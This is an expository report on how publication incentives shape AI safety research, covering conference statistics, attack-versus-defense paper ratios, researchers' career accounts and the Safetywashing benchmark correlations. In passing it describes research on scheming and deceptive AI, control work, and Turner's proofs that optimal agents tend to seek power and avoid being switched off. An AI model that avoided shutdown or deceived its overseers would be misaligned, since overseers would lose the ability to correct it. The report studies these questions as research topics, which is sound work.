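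Researchers can disagree about whether the same person's work counts as safety research, depending on how broadly they define it. Skade, a forum writer, complained that holders of an Open Philanthropy fellowship had published little relevant to AI safety in 2019 and 2020. One of the fellows replied that safety had motivated about a dozen of their own papers. Those papers dealt with deep learning problems that well-known safety agendas had called for work on, though the fellow conceded that they didn't resemble the research people shared on the forum. The fellow is a safety researcher who succeeded at conferences by a broad definition, but an example of what Skade was complaining about by a narrow one.

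### Safety authors and ethics authors

The 2026 classification treats ethics and fairness as a separate class, and the people who write those papers mostly belong to a separate community. Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

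Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. Among the 4,564 people left, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category.

They also measured how often a short chain of coauthors connects a safety author to an ethics author. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network.

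Some of their other results make the divide look less severe. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists, so many established researchers have at least touched on both subjects. Two ethics authors were less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than an ethics author and a safety author. Roytburg and Miller worry that the connection between the two groups is fragile because 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many coauthors.

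Ethics researchers and researchers on catastrophic risk have different places to publish. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, 814 of 890 papers passed both of Roytburg and Miller's filters, compared with 1,038 of 15,407 at NeurIPS. The ethics conferences are small, and the three covered in *Whose Safety?* (2026) contributed 2.5% of its 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Still, an ethics researcher can submit to a peer-reviewed conference where nearly everyone shares the same concerns. Researchers on catastrophic risk have had no such conference of similar standing, so they submit to the general conferences or don't publish at conferences. The nearest equivalent is probably the young conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose proceedings included Roytburg and Miller's paper in July 2026.

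Ethics researchers also have trouble with legibility. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers often object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. Many ethics researchers, in turn, object that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people AI already harms. If the engineers' objection influences reviewers at the general conferences, the incentives there would discourage conceptual research on present harms as well as future ones.

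### Attacks and defenses

The earlier evidence on negative results raised the possibility that conferences reward people more for breaking safety measures than for building them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, makes a similar complaint about AI security, the study of how people can attack AI systems and protect them. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys, and the average ratio was 2.15 in the 15 that gave enough information to calculate one.

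The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's internals, cites 172 attacks and five defenses. Another, on mathematically certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. With duplicates left in, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attacks for every defense. Removing the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and removing both reviews raises it to 1.51.

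Zhang attributes the scarcity of published defenses to the different standards that attackers and defenders face. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions. A defense has to hold up against many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model much worse at its job. Attackers can also get another paper by using a known technique on a new model. Companies have little reason to publish the protections they use, so defenses may be more common than the literature suggests.

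The machine learning conferences, which matter most for this question, do not fit the complaint that publishing favors attacks over defenses. In Zhang's sample, all three published slightly more defenses than attacks, with 0.82 attacks per defense at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Specialist security conferences and journals published 2.10 attacks per defense. Computer vision conferences also strongly favored attacks, with 4.64 per defense at CVPR. Perhaps machine learning reviewers like defenses because they can be presented as new methods that beat earlier ones on a test, which Karl's team say reviewers look for. Conference culture seems to matter as much as the topic.

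Zhang considers the objection that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, and replies that if attacks were only an early stage, the gap should have narrowed between 2017 and 2022, but it widened. Zhang partly accepts another objection, that security needs people to put existing defenses into practice more than it needs new papers. The data come from citations in reviews, so they reflect what the reviewers found worth citing, and Zhang acknowledges that they may not represent alignment or governance research. They therefore don't show whether a new defense against a scheming AI would be hard to publish.

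### Testing an earlier forecast

Before most of this growth, a forum commenter predicted that academic AI safety research would be "safety but not alignment", deal with near-term problems and do little to prevent extinction. It would favor tractable problems over neglected ones, and some of it would accidentally speed up AI progress. But because academia is so large, the commenter thought perhaps 0.05% of the work would be critical for alignment.

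The forecast's "not alignment" was wrong if taken literally. Alignment training and scalable oversight account for 621 of the 2,328 papers, or 27%, and many of the interpretability papers could bear on alignment too. But the commenter probably meant only work on whether people could control a system far more capable than today's. If that work is approximated by the papers on scheming and deception, agent foundations, control and model organisms, it accounts for 75 papers, or 3.2%, and the forecast was mostly right.

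Neither test is quite fair, because the proceedings mix university papers with company papers and the published totals do not split subtopics by who did the work. Someone could use the public data to compare the papers that have a tracked connection with those that don't. If the unconnected papers leaned much further toward red-teaming and robustness, that would support the forecast. If the two groups had the same mix, the commenter would have been describing conference papers in general, and dedicated safety organizations would be publishing the same kinds of work at these conferences.

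The rest of the forecast is harder to check. The 2026 project did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because the team found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes disagreed about it. The critical 0.05% would be about one paper out of 2,328, and it may take decades for people to agree on which one.

### What the proceedings leave out

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, and the conference accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. Any count of that year's proceedings therefore leaves out more than 14,000 submissions, some of them presumably about safety.

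Without data on submissions, safety's share of accepted papers has several possible explanations. If 8% of submissions concern safety and reviewers accept them at the same rate as other papers, safety makes up 8% of the proceedings. The share is also about 8% if 10% of submissions concern safety but reviewers accept only 22% of them, compared with 28% of the rest. In the second case, safety researchers would face a penalty that could not be seen in the growing share of accepted papers.

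Much safety work also never goes to a conference. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, mostly preprints. Its creator, a former trader who was new to the field, started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read the ones that seemed to be about safety. The database overlaps with the proceedings to an unknown extent, so subtracting one total from the other wouldn't show how many papers never went to a conference.

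A search that relies on citations also misses relevant work. This one missed most blog posts and, at first, two papers from the interpretability series that Anthropic researchers publish on their own website. A former member of that team suggested that the search had missed the papers because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. The database's creator concluded that most papers in it were not substantive, and blamed people who wanted citations and good jobs more than they wanted to prevent catastrophe. This is a newcomer's impression from reading summaries, but it gives some reason to doubt that moving from conferences to preprints gets rid of the problem. Many preprints are submitted to conferences anyway.

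### Acceptance rates by subject

Comparing acceptance rates between topics would directly test whether reviewers disadvantage safety papers. The closest available figures come from *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), which covers 146 topics between 2021 and 2026. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, and rates by topic ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from images.

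With 146 topics, a few will have unusual acceptance rates by luck. But 59 topics had rates that differed from the overall rate at the 5% significance level, and 19 still did under the strictest correction for making so many comparisons. Topic also helped to predict acceptance after the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores and the year. So papers on some topics are accepted more often than others, though better papers on those topics could explain part of the difference.

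The evidence on safety itself is mixed. A "societal/fairness" label that appeared only in 2024 was among the most disadvantaged in that analysis, which notes that unclear definitions may be partly to blame. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports a human acceptance rate of 30% for societal considerations at ICLR 2024, about the same as for optimization (31%) and robotics (32%) and well below learning theory (50%). The high rate for theory supports the critics who say that reviewers favor it, but the rate for societal considerations suggests no special penalty.

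Neither result is much evidence about catastrophic risk, because the category is so broad. Its full name at ICLR 2024 was "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy", and *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) counted 535 papers under it. Studies of bias in hiring software and of deceptive AI would both go there, while interpretability papers might go in another category.

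ICLR makes its rejected papers public, so someone could run the 2026 project's classifier on every submission. If 8% of the ICLR 2026 submissions concerned safety, there would be about 1,560 of them, enough to detect with some confidence a difference of four percentage points between the acceptance rates of safety papers and all others. The smallest subtopics would have too few submissions for this. Agent foundations, at 1.2% of safety papers, would have about 18, so only a gap of 20 points or more would stand out from chance. Combining several years of data would help, but reviewers' tastes might change over that time.

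Equal acceptance rates would not be conclusive either, because researchers choose what to submit. If they sent only their most polished work on scheming to ICLR, it could have a normal acceptance rate even if reviewers were harder on it. Acceptance rates also exclude projects that researchers abandoned before submitting anything.

### Following authors from topic to topic

A study would have to follow safety researchers over time to find out whether they are leaving harder questions. It could start with everyone who wrote about safety between 2018 and 2022 in conference papers, preprints or Alignment Forum posts. A language model could label the topic of everything they wrote before and since. The study would then sort people by what they were doing in 2026: working on the same topic, working on a different one, or no longer publishing.

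Comparing these groups across starting topics would separate the effect of people responding to incentives, seen in topic switches, from selection, seen in departures. Researchers would also need to check employment records, because someone who joined a company and stopped publishing may still be working on the same question. They would need to match people on earlier citations and training to account for stronger students choosing more publishable topics.

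In most cases, a paper should count as evidence of only its lead author's choice of topic. Safety papers can have dozens of authors, and someone who helped with the experiments may not have chosen the question. The last author is often the advisor, whose choice of topic may reflect a grant.

Luck decides many borderline cases in peer review, which allows a sharper test. A study could take ICLR submissions with scores close to the cutoff and compare what the accepted and rejected lead authors worked on over the next two years. The two groups would otherwise be much alike, so if rejection made scheming researchers change topic much more often than robustness researchers, that would be good evidence that review decisions influence what researchers study.

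There may not yet be enough borderline papers for this comparison. The three conferences together have accepted only 75 papers on scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms in eight years, and only some of those were borderline. A first attempt could compare larger subtopics, such as scalable oversight and red-teaming, though papers on both are already fairly easy to publish. Matching people across sites would also take a lot of work, because many forum writers use pseudonyms.

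## What safety researchers say about career pressure

Publication records rarely show why a safety researcher changed topic, but some researchers have explained their choices, mostly on forums. They include professors, PhD students and people who left academia. Most describe some pressure to do publishable work, but they disagree about how strong it is and whether employers outside academia are any better.

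### Choosing to be a professor

David Krueger wrote *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) just after taking a tenure-track post at Cambridge. His main argument for academia over industry was that professors train more people. He guessed that he could train about ten new researchers in five years as a professor and about three at a company. The advantage would compound if those ten each trained ten more, though most PhD graduates don't become professors. He also disliked coding, did not want a boss, and thought a tenured professor could criticize technology companies more freely than an employee. He did not list pressure to publish among academia's drawbacks, and he later urged safety researchers outside academia to publish.

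One researcher replied that the field would grow more through good research that gave newcomers problems to work on than through direct mentoring. Another pointed out that nearly all the important work on language models over the previous three years had come from industry. A safety professor in that area might have an effect only through students who left for companies. Krueger suggested partnerships with industry and more government money, and said he was more optimistic than most people about research on small, simplified problems.

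A year into the job, Krueger reviewed his decision. People choosing between academia and industry had given him three main reasons for choosing industry: advanced AI might arrive soon, they needed access to large models, and academic incentives favored topics less relevant to existential risk. He agreed that the incentives were real, and thought it might be worth following them to some extent to get a faculty job. But he said that safety work was getting easier to do in academia, that top conferences were publishing it, and that doing it might be a good career move within about five years. He also said that students with the right advisor could already have almost total freedom.

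His forecast has held up well in one respect. Safety's share of papers at the big conferences has grown about eightfold since 2022, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But very little of that growth has been in work on scheming or agent foundations.

Krueger also thought the incentives outside academia were poor. Companies have a reason to build products whether or not they should. From what he had heard, the alignment forums lacked machine learning's standards of rigor, so trends and celebrity had too much influence on which research people admired. One person who replied expected forum writers to start inventing terminology and using mathematics to impress, as academics do, but hoped that people who believed the future was at stake would be less willing to publish just for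 their careers.

Another researcher agreed with Krueger about rigor. People often told this researcher that you "cannot publish" on certain topics, but the researcher found this was rarely true. Unfamiliar work took more effort to explain and justify, but reviewers respected novel work that was done well. The researcher also thought that computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research, and that machine learning put too much weight on new algorithms and too little on careful tests of existing systems.

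Even if every topic is publishable, the extra work some topics require can matter a great deal to a researcher's career. If a paper on an unfamiliar safety question takes 50% longer to make publishable, a student with time for six ordinary papers could write only four. That is a respectable record, but the student might miss out on jobs that go to people with six.

Much of the thread concerned whether work can be clear without being rigorous. One commenter wanted the forums to aim for clarity and treat rigor as a useful but imperfect sign of it, and added that people can see the progress a rigorous field has made but not the progress it missed by neglecting speculative work. Krueger doubted that people could be very clear about many questions in AI without formal definitions or carefully described experiments, and gave arguments over what counts as "optimization" as an example. Another commenter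 replied that plenty of good books contain neither proofs nor experiments, and that many people who try to write this way about alignment lack practice at it. Conference standards exclude little worthwhile conceptual work if Krueger is right, but if the others are right, reviewers turn away arguments that readers could have understood and used.

Krueger's views on AI risk also affect how he sees academia. In an interview, he said he did not think technical research could make advanced AI existentially safe, so the world would need enough agreement to refrain from building some systems. Getting that agreement requires persuading many people, including other academics, and conference papers are one way to reach them. Someone who expects a small group to find a technical solution has less reason to spend months trying to satisfy reviewers.

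### Asking academics to work on safety

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, was a PhD student in Tübingen when he wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He had discussed the subject with 100 to 200 academics, mostly PhD students, at poster sessions, talks and group meetings. Most were more open to it than he had expected. They also knew that safety was not an established academic field and that if they worked on it, they might be unable to publish or lose the respect of other academics.

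Many of the academics Hobbhahn talked to about AI safety asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in reframing their existing topic to sound like AI safety than in changing their research substantially. He thought this was understandable given the risks for a typical PhD student. He warned that people who want credit for working on safety start to rationalize how their research relates to it, and admitted he had once done so. This is some evidence that part of the growth in safety papers comes from relabeling existing work, though he did not count how many people did this.

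He had more success when he suggested a topic close to people's existing work. For example, he would point people who used reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, toward designing better rewards, and people who worked on neural networks toward interpretability. Often they cared most about seeing a way to combine safety with an academic career. They also tended to take a paper seriously where they would have dismissed a blog post, even if the paper was a preprint that no reviewer had seen. A student would still need accepted papers to get a job, though.

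Hobbhahn found that people were less likely to take him seriously if he began with existential risk, so he usually talked about uncontrollable systems or interpretability instead. The proposed experiment on framing would test for this kind of penalty. His conversations were not a controlled experiment, because he probably also got better at explaining the subject over the years. Starting with other topics may also affect who joins the field. People drawn in by a talk on interpretability might do excellent work without ever choosing research questions for their relevance to catastrophic risk.

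Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though he spoke with only a handful. He offered three possible explanations, of which only the first is a career incentive: their status depended on their current field, they had more power and experience than he did, or they had seen many waves of AI hype come to nothing.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers more systematically in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Of the 55 who were asked whether they wanted to work on alignment, or who brought it up, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to ask people who rejected the arguments for risk. If none of the other 42 would have been interested, the share of all 97 would be 13%.

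Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, have a more specific research question or get incentives to work on it. The published summary groups these answers together, so it does not show how many people asked for money, jobs or publications. Some of those who were not interested had other priorities or skills, and others wanted to see examples of alignment problems in current systems first.

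ChatGPT was released later that year and soon provided such examples. A lack of examples is a different obstacle from career pressure, but the two are connected because a researcher who can measure a problem can also publish on it.

Five to six months after the interviews, 51% of participants said that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Hobbhahn had similarly noticed that even people who agreed that safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did. Incentives could explain this, but so could the effort of learning a new subject, or a belief that other people are already handling the problem, which the organizers of the Gates study often encountered.

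### Whether a PhD helps or corrupts safety research

Adam Gleave argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that a PhD is usually the best training for people who want to lead research with their own distinct direction. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a safety research institute, and finished his PhD at Berkeley in 2022. He emphasized mentoring, because an experienced advisor can often see at once that an idea is a dead end, while testing it might take a student six months. The student can therefore get feedback on ideas every week. A student with a hands-off advisor also has three to five years to work on almost anything, which is enough time for two or more ambitious projects.

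Gleave conceded much of the critics' case. He wrote that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. He described academic incentives as "mostly unrelated to real-world impact" except in departments where others care about alignment. He also wrote that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work. Their funding is guaranteed for several years, so either they are thinking about the next job or, like Wentworth's Carol, they avoid difficult problems without much outside pressure.

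Incentives that are unrelated to impact do more harm when projects differ more in value. Suppose a student picks the most publishable of ten ideas, and publishability is unrelated to value. If the ideas are worth 1 through 10, the student's choice is worth 5.5 on average, a little over half as much as the best. If one idea is worth 100 and the rest are worth 1 each, the average is 10.9, about a ninth of the best. A bioengineer who advises people in effective altruism on PhDs made this argument in another discussion, reasoning that because cost-effectiveness varies enormously in other areas, even a small gap between what academia rewards and what is good would do a lot of harm.

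A critic replied to Gleave that the main problem was that many PhD programs teach bad research methods and obscure writing, and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless a student could find an advisor who did clear and honest research. Gleave agreed that some labs put publishing above everything else and that students should avoid them. But he thought even a mediocre program teaches students to compare their method with a sensible baseline, repeat experiments and report how uncertain the results are. He said safety researchers without a PhD or close mentoring often skipped these steps. He had also seen people do well under poor advisors, though he granted that universities might simply have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

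Another commenter on Gleave's post thought that people motivated by existential risk should avoid PhDs that did not contribute directly to alignment. But the commenter rejected the argument that a PhD takes too long, arguing that if it made someone's later research three times as good, they could do that research for half as long and still achieve 1.5 times as much. The threefold gain was a guess, and the calculation assumes the work will still matter when the student graduates.

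In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, someone who had quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany wrote that academics often asked whether a project idea would make a publishable and popular paper before asking whether it would make AI safer, and that grant committees rewarded prestigious publications and fashionable topics. The former student thought that other organizations had comparable pressures, but that academia had less of a culture of thinking about impact.

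The same person had planned from the start to review the decision to do a PhD, and left after realizing they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed their work had an impact. In the post, they also blamed long waits for feedback, little supervision and academics' distance from the companies that might use their results. A participant in the discussion had regularly dropped experiments for lack of computing power. Even for people who complain about academia, publication is therefore only one influence on which projects get done.

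A commenter who disagreed with the post said that a PhD is the easiest way for people without one to get research funding, and that students could solve many of the other problems by choosing their research strategically. The commenter was also advertising a doctoral program at Lancaster University.

The bioengineer was much harsher. They wrote that people who had not worked in top labs could not really understand how bad the incentives were, and that a researcher would come to justify foolish projects on the grounds of their impact. They said that reaching tenure could take 10 to 15 years, and that changing research direction along the way badly hurt a researcher's job prospects. They estimated that for every person who got a faculty post, about five equally talented people did not, partly because of whose risky projects happened to succeed.

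A computer scientist replied that the pressure was weaker in their field, since most tenure-track professors at top universities get tenure. They cited tenure rates from 65% at Harvard to 90% at some other universities, and guessed that the rate in top computer science departments was about 80%. They thought a typical professor could therefore spend some research time on less popular topics, but not on something that nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about. They also had the impression that professors without tenure push their students harder to publish. If so, the competition for professorships affects the research of students who may never apply for one.

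### Papers their authors came to doubt

Two researchers have criticized their own successful papers. One, a bioengineer, said that their most successful publication did almost nothing for safety and mostly sped up progress in biotechnology. They were still not sure they had been right to work on it, and thought the paper would at best be justified if the reputation it brought let them do something very good later.

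Alex Turner's case comes from the center of AI safety. While he was a PhD student at Oregon State University, he and his coauthors published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* at NeurIPS in 2021. The paper proves that, in certain environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy (a way of acting that earns the most possible reward) that keeps options open and avoids being switched off. For example, an agent might have four possible outcomes, one that follows if it is switched off and three that are available only if it stays on. A random ranking of the four outcomes will put one of those three first 75% of the time.

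A forum commenter cited the paper as proof that an author can reframe the alignment problem and still publish the result. But Turner had doubts even before the conference. In September 2021, he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed like an improper way to think about the properties people want from a transformative AI. On his website, TurnTrout, he now calls the setting of optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment.

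Trained systems are not optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the earlier work to agents that learn and make imperfect decisions. Turner thinks this follow-up, also published at NeurIPS, is better for explaining the danger to machine learning researchers because it might apply to realistic training. He has also said he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. When a colleague asked why, he told them to imagine a history in which people solved alignment only because of that work, which he did not find plausible.

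This is weak evidence about career pressure. Turner does not blame conferences for his choice of topic in these remarks, and a conference accepted his correction as well as the original. But the case does show that reviewers can check proofs more easily than they can judge whether a perfect optimizer is a good stand-in for a trained system. Philosophers have since argued that theorems of this kind do not establish the conclusion that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

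### Pressure in other workplaces

Safety researchers who leave academia describe different pressures. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial demands at OpenAI, but that the situation is probably somewhat different now. The former employee who described OpenAI's review of papers also said that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides.

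David Bau (2025), an academic, warns students that companies will trade away researchers' freedom when competition intensifies. Students who have gone to companies often object that Google is different or that OpenAI is a nonprofit. He believes recent years have proved him right. He has an interest in keeping talented people in universities, but the former OpenAI employee, who does not, gave a similar account.

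Public attention can also replace conference approval. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference begins, which weakens the incentive to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if a researcher's standing depends on likes. Public attention helps researchers whose work reviewers misjudge, but a long argument with no striking result may do as badly on social media as at a conference.

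### How another applied field hides its work

Researchers who use AI to help poor or neglected communities have given more detailed accounts of how they adapt their work for reviewers. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 26 of them, which took place between March and August 2025 and averaged about 43 minutes. Most worked at universities in richer countries.

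One participant described trying to publish field work early in their career, when no suitable conference existed. The only way was to "smuggle it in" by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the field work as an application. The researcher then spent a lot of effort on unnecessary improvements to the method. One of the study's authors similarly added, to satisfy traditional reviewers, trivial theorems about how hard a problem was to compute.

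In both cases, the researchers kept their topic but had to spend extra time. A count of conference topics would not show this, because the field work would still be there, in a section that reviewers gave little weight. Safety researchers may make the same compromise. Someone who wants to know whether a model hides its intentions could add a new detection method to get the study published, and then spend months making that method outperform existing ones.

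Other participants said career pressure changed their work or would lead people to avoid it. One said that a PhD student who tries to get a system into use may face months of engineering with no clear route to a paper, while classmates publish three papers a year. Another said that if they had cared only about novelty, their partner organization might never have used their methods. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that researchers set aside valuable projects that academic incentives don't reward.

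Publishing was only one of many obstacles, though. Partner organizations lacked money, staff and data, and some did not want the technology. When one team took an AI system for wildlife protection to rangers, the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. Similarly, a safety researcher may blame reviewers for ignoring work that AI companies would not have used either.

The comparison has limits. A community organization can tell researchers whether a tool helped, but nobody can yet say whether a study of future AI systems prevented a catastrophe. Social-impact researchers also gained their own conference tracks. The participant's story of disguising field work dates from before those tracks existed, which suggests that a dedicated venue can reduce the need to do so.

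### How much the accounts can be trusted

Most of these writers recommend what they did themselves. Krueger took a faculty job and enjoyed it tremendously. Gleave finished his PhD and recommends doing one, while the student who quit says quitting turned out great. They may all be right about their own lives, but people have a motive to think well of a decision they gave up a lot for, and forum posts come from people who feel strongly enough to write them.

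Admissions that make the writer look worse deserve more weight. Hobbhahn gained nothing by admitting that he had stretched the meaning of safety. Turner gained nothing by sharing his regrets, and the participant who padded papers with needless improvements gained nothing by saying so. Gleave's concession about academic incentives weakened his own argument. These accounts show that the pressure exists and changes some people's work, but not how common it is.

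The larger samples also miss people who never got into the field. Gates drew on people who had submitted papers to top conferences, and Majumdar and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published in the field's own venues. Neither sample would include someone who wanted to study deceptive AI, couldn't find an advisor and took a software job instead. A selection effect removes these people from the field, and they have little reason to post on a safety forum years later.

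People also do not always know their own motives. A student who learns from an advisor's reactions which ideas are promising may later find the publishable ones more interesting, and would truthfully deny giving in to pressure. Hobbhahn noticed that people usually do not mean to fool themselves when they relabel their work. Conversely, a researcher whose project failed because the idea was poor may prefer to blame the incentives.

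A better survey would start with a list of everyone who entered the field during some period, taken from training programs, grant records and early papers, and would try hard to reach the people who had left. It would ask about events, which people can report more reliably than motives. For instance, it could ask respondents about the last safety project they considered and dropped, what they did instead, and who employed them and where their income came from at the time. It could then ask what they would work on with five years of guaranteed salary.

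A survey could also ask people to choose between pairs of invented projects that differed at random in their chance of acceptance, length and likely value for preventing catastrophe. Researchers could then estimate how much of that value people would give up for a better chance of publication, much as Myers inferred scientists' dislike of new topics from their grant applications. Students, professors, company staff and independent researchers would all see the same kinds of pairs, so differences between their answers would give some evidence of how their circumstances affect their choices. But respondents might give more weight to preventing catastrophe on a questionnaire than they do with a real job application coming up, so the survey would still need the question about dropped projects.

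If 40% of university researchers and 25% of company researchers had dropped a project mainly because it would be hard to publish, the survey would need about 150 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 300 invitations per group if half of the people replied.

Some questions are too embarrassing to ask directly, such as whether a researcher has called something safety work mainly to get it funded or accepted. Survey researchers can instead give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the embarrassing one, then ask each person only how many are true. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people for whom the fifth statement is true, without revealing any individual's answer to it. If answers typically varied by about one statement, detecting an admission rate of 20%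 would take nearly 400 people in each half. Because the field is small, the first such survey might have to include everyone who has published a safety paper, even those who worked in the field only briefly.

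## Research lines that changed as they entered mainstream machine learning

Unlike a personal account, the history of a research line covers many careers, and the order of events can help separate the effects of publication rewards from other causes, such as commercial demand or a method that worked. A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety can help establish that order. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a primary source. Its creator also counted arXiv preprints on 23 topics by searching titles and abstracts for chosen phrases.

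### From safety proposal to product training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started as an answer to a safety problem. Designers cannot write a formula for everything they want from an AI, and a system that maximizes an incomplete formula may do harm. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The dataset's creator traces the method from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research questions, to a 2017 paper by Christiano, Jan Leike and others. The dataset lists no later event for this line of work, but preprints on it multiplied.

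| Year | Preprints on RLHF and related methods | Preprints on mechanistic interpretability | Safety preprints, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

The last column comes from a separate search for safety phrases, so it does not contain everything in the other two. Its count grew elevenfold in four years, while the RLHF count grew 71-fold. If RLHF research had grown only as fast as safety research, there would have been about 270 RLHF preprints in 2025.

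The creator infers that RLHF vanished from safety conversations because it became the standard way to fine-tune commercial language models and was absorbed into mainstream machine learning. The counts support the claim about adoption, but they don't show that safety researchers stopped discussing RLHF, and alignment training is still the second-largest safety subtopic at the big conferences. Some of the growth in the counts also comes from new terminology. The search included direct preference optimization, an alternative introduced only in 2023 that doesn't use a separate reward model, and the creator warns that phrases such as "RLHF" reached arXiv later than the work they describe.

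The timing suggests that commercial use was the main cause. The count rose more than sixfold from 2022 to 2023, just after ChatGPT showed what a model trained with RLHF could do. One forum writer argued that ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly without being helpful, so techniques for making AI obedient speed up the industry. Conference rewards probably explain more of what came next. Once companies had released models to experiment on, a student could change one part of the training recipe, show a higher score on a standard test and have a paper within months.

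The original safety question is harder to turn into a paper like that. RLHF depends on human judgment, so it may fail on work that people cannot judge. Scalable oversight, which studies this problem, has had about a third as many conference papers as alignment training. The dataset's creator asks who will keep track of a safety method's failures once people no longer consider the method a safety topic.

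### Safety scores that rise with capability

Preference training makes a model more useful and, by some measures, better aligned, so a company can improve its product and report progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety benchmarks allow this. The paper first calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from their results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. After the tests were put on a common scale, the score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It captured 70.8% of the variation between the models.

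They then arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
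| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that an AI judge prefers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

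Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general ability. A company can raise its score on those benchmarks by training a bigger model. Some of the best base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, beat many chat models on MT-Bench, a test researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why people present gains in capability as safety research. Work by safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the label automatically, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. Skade and others complain about the same kind of pressure from funding, though here researchers change the label rather than the topic. The paper's correlations cannot show anyone's motives, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens.

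Ren and colleagues' choice of benchmarks is also open to challenge. GPQA's designers wanted questions hard enough to test whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. They did not intend a high score to show that a model is safe. Ren and colleagues reply that research using such datasets mostly produces better methods for answering questions.

A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also rewards correct answers, and it correlated at 95.5% with accuracy across language models. Ren and colleagues accept that it may fairly compare two ways of adjusting the same model's confidence, but they doubt that researchers will limit it to that use. Researchers who first studied how well image classifiers handle corrupted images proposed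 scores that adjusted for general ability, but later work drifted toward scores that did not.

The sample also has only 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. At that size, a correlation of 62.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 81%, so Chatbot Arena's true correlation might be below the 40% that the paper treats as low.

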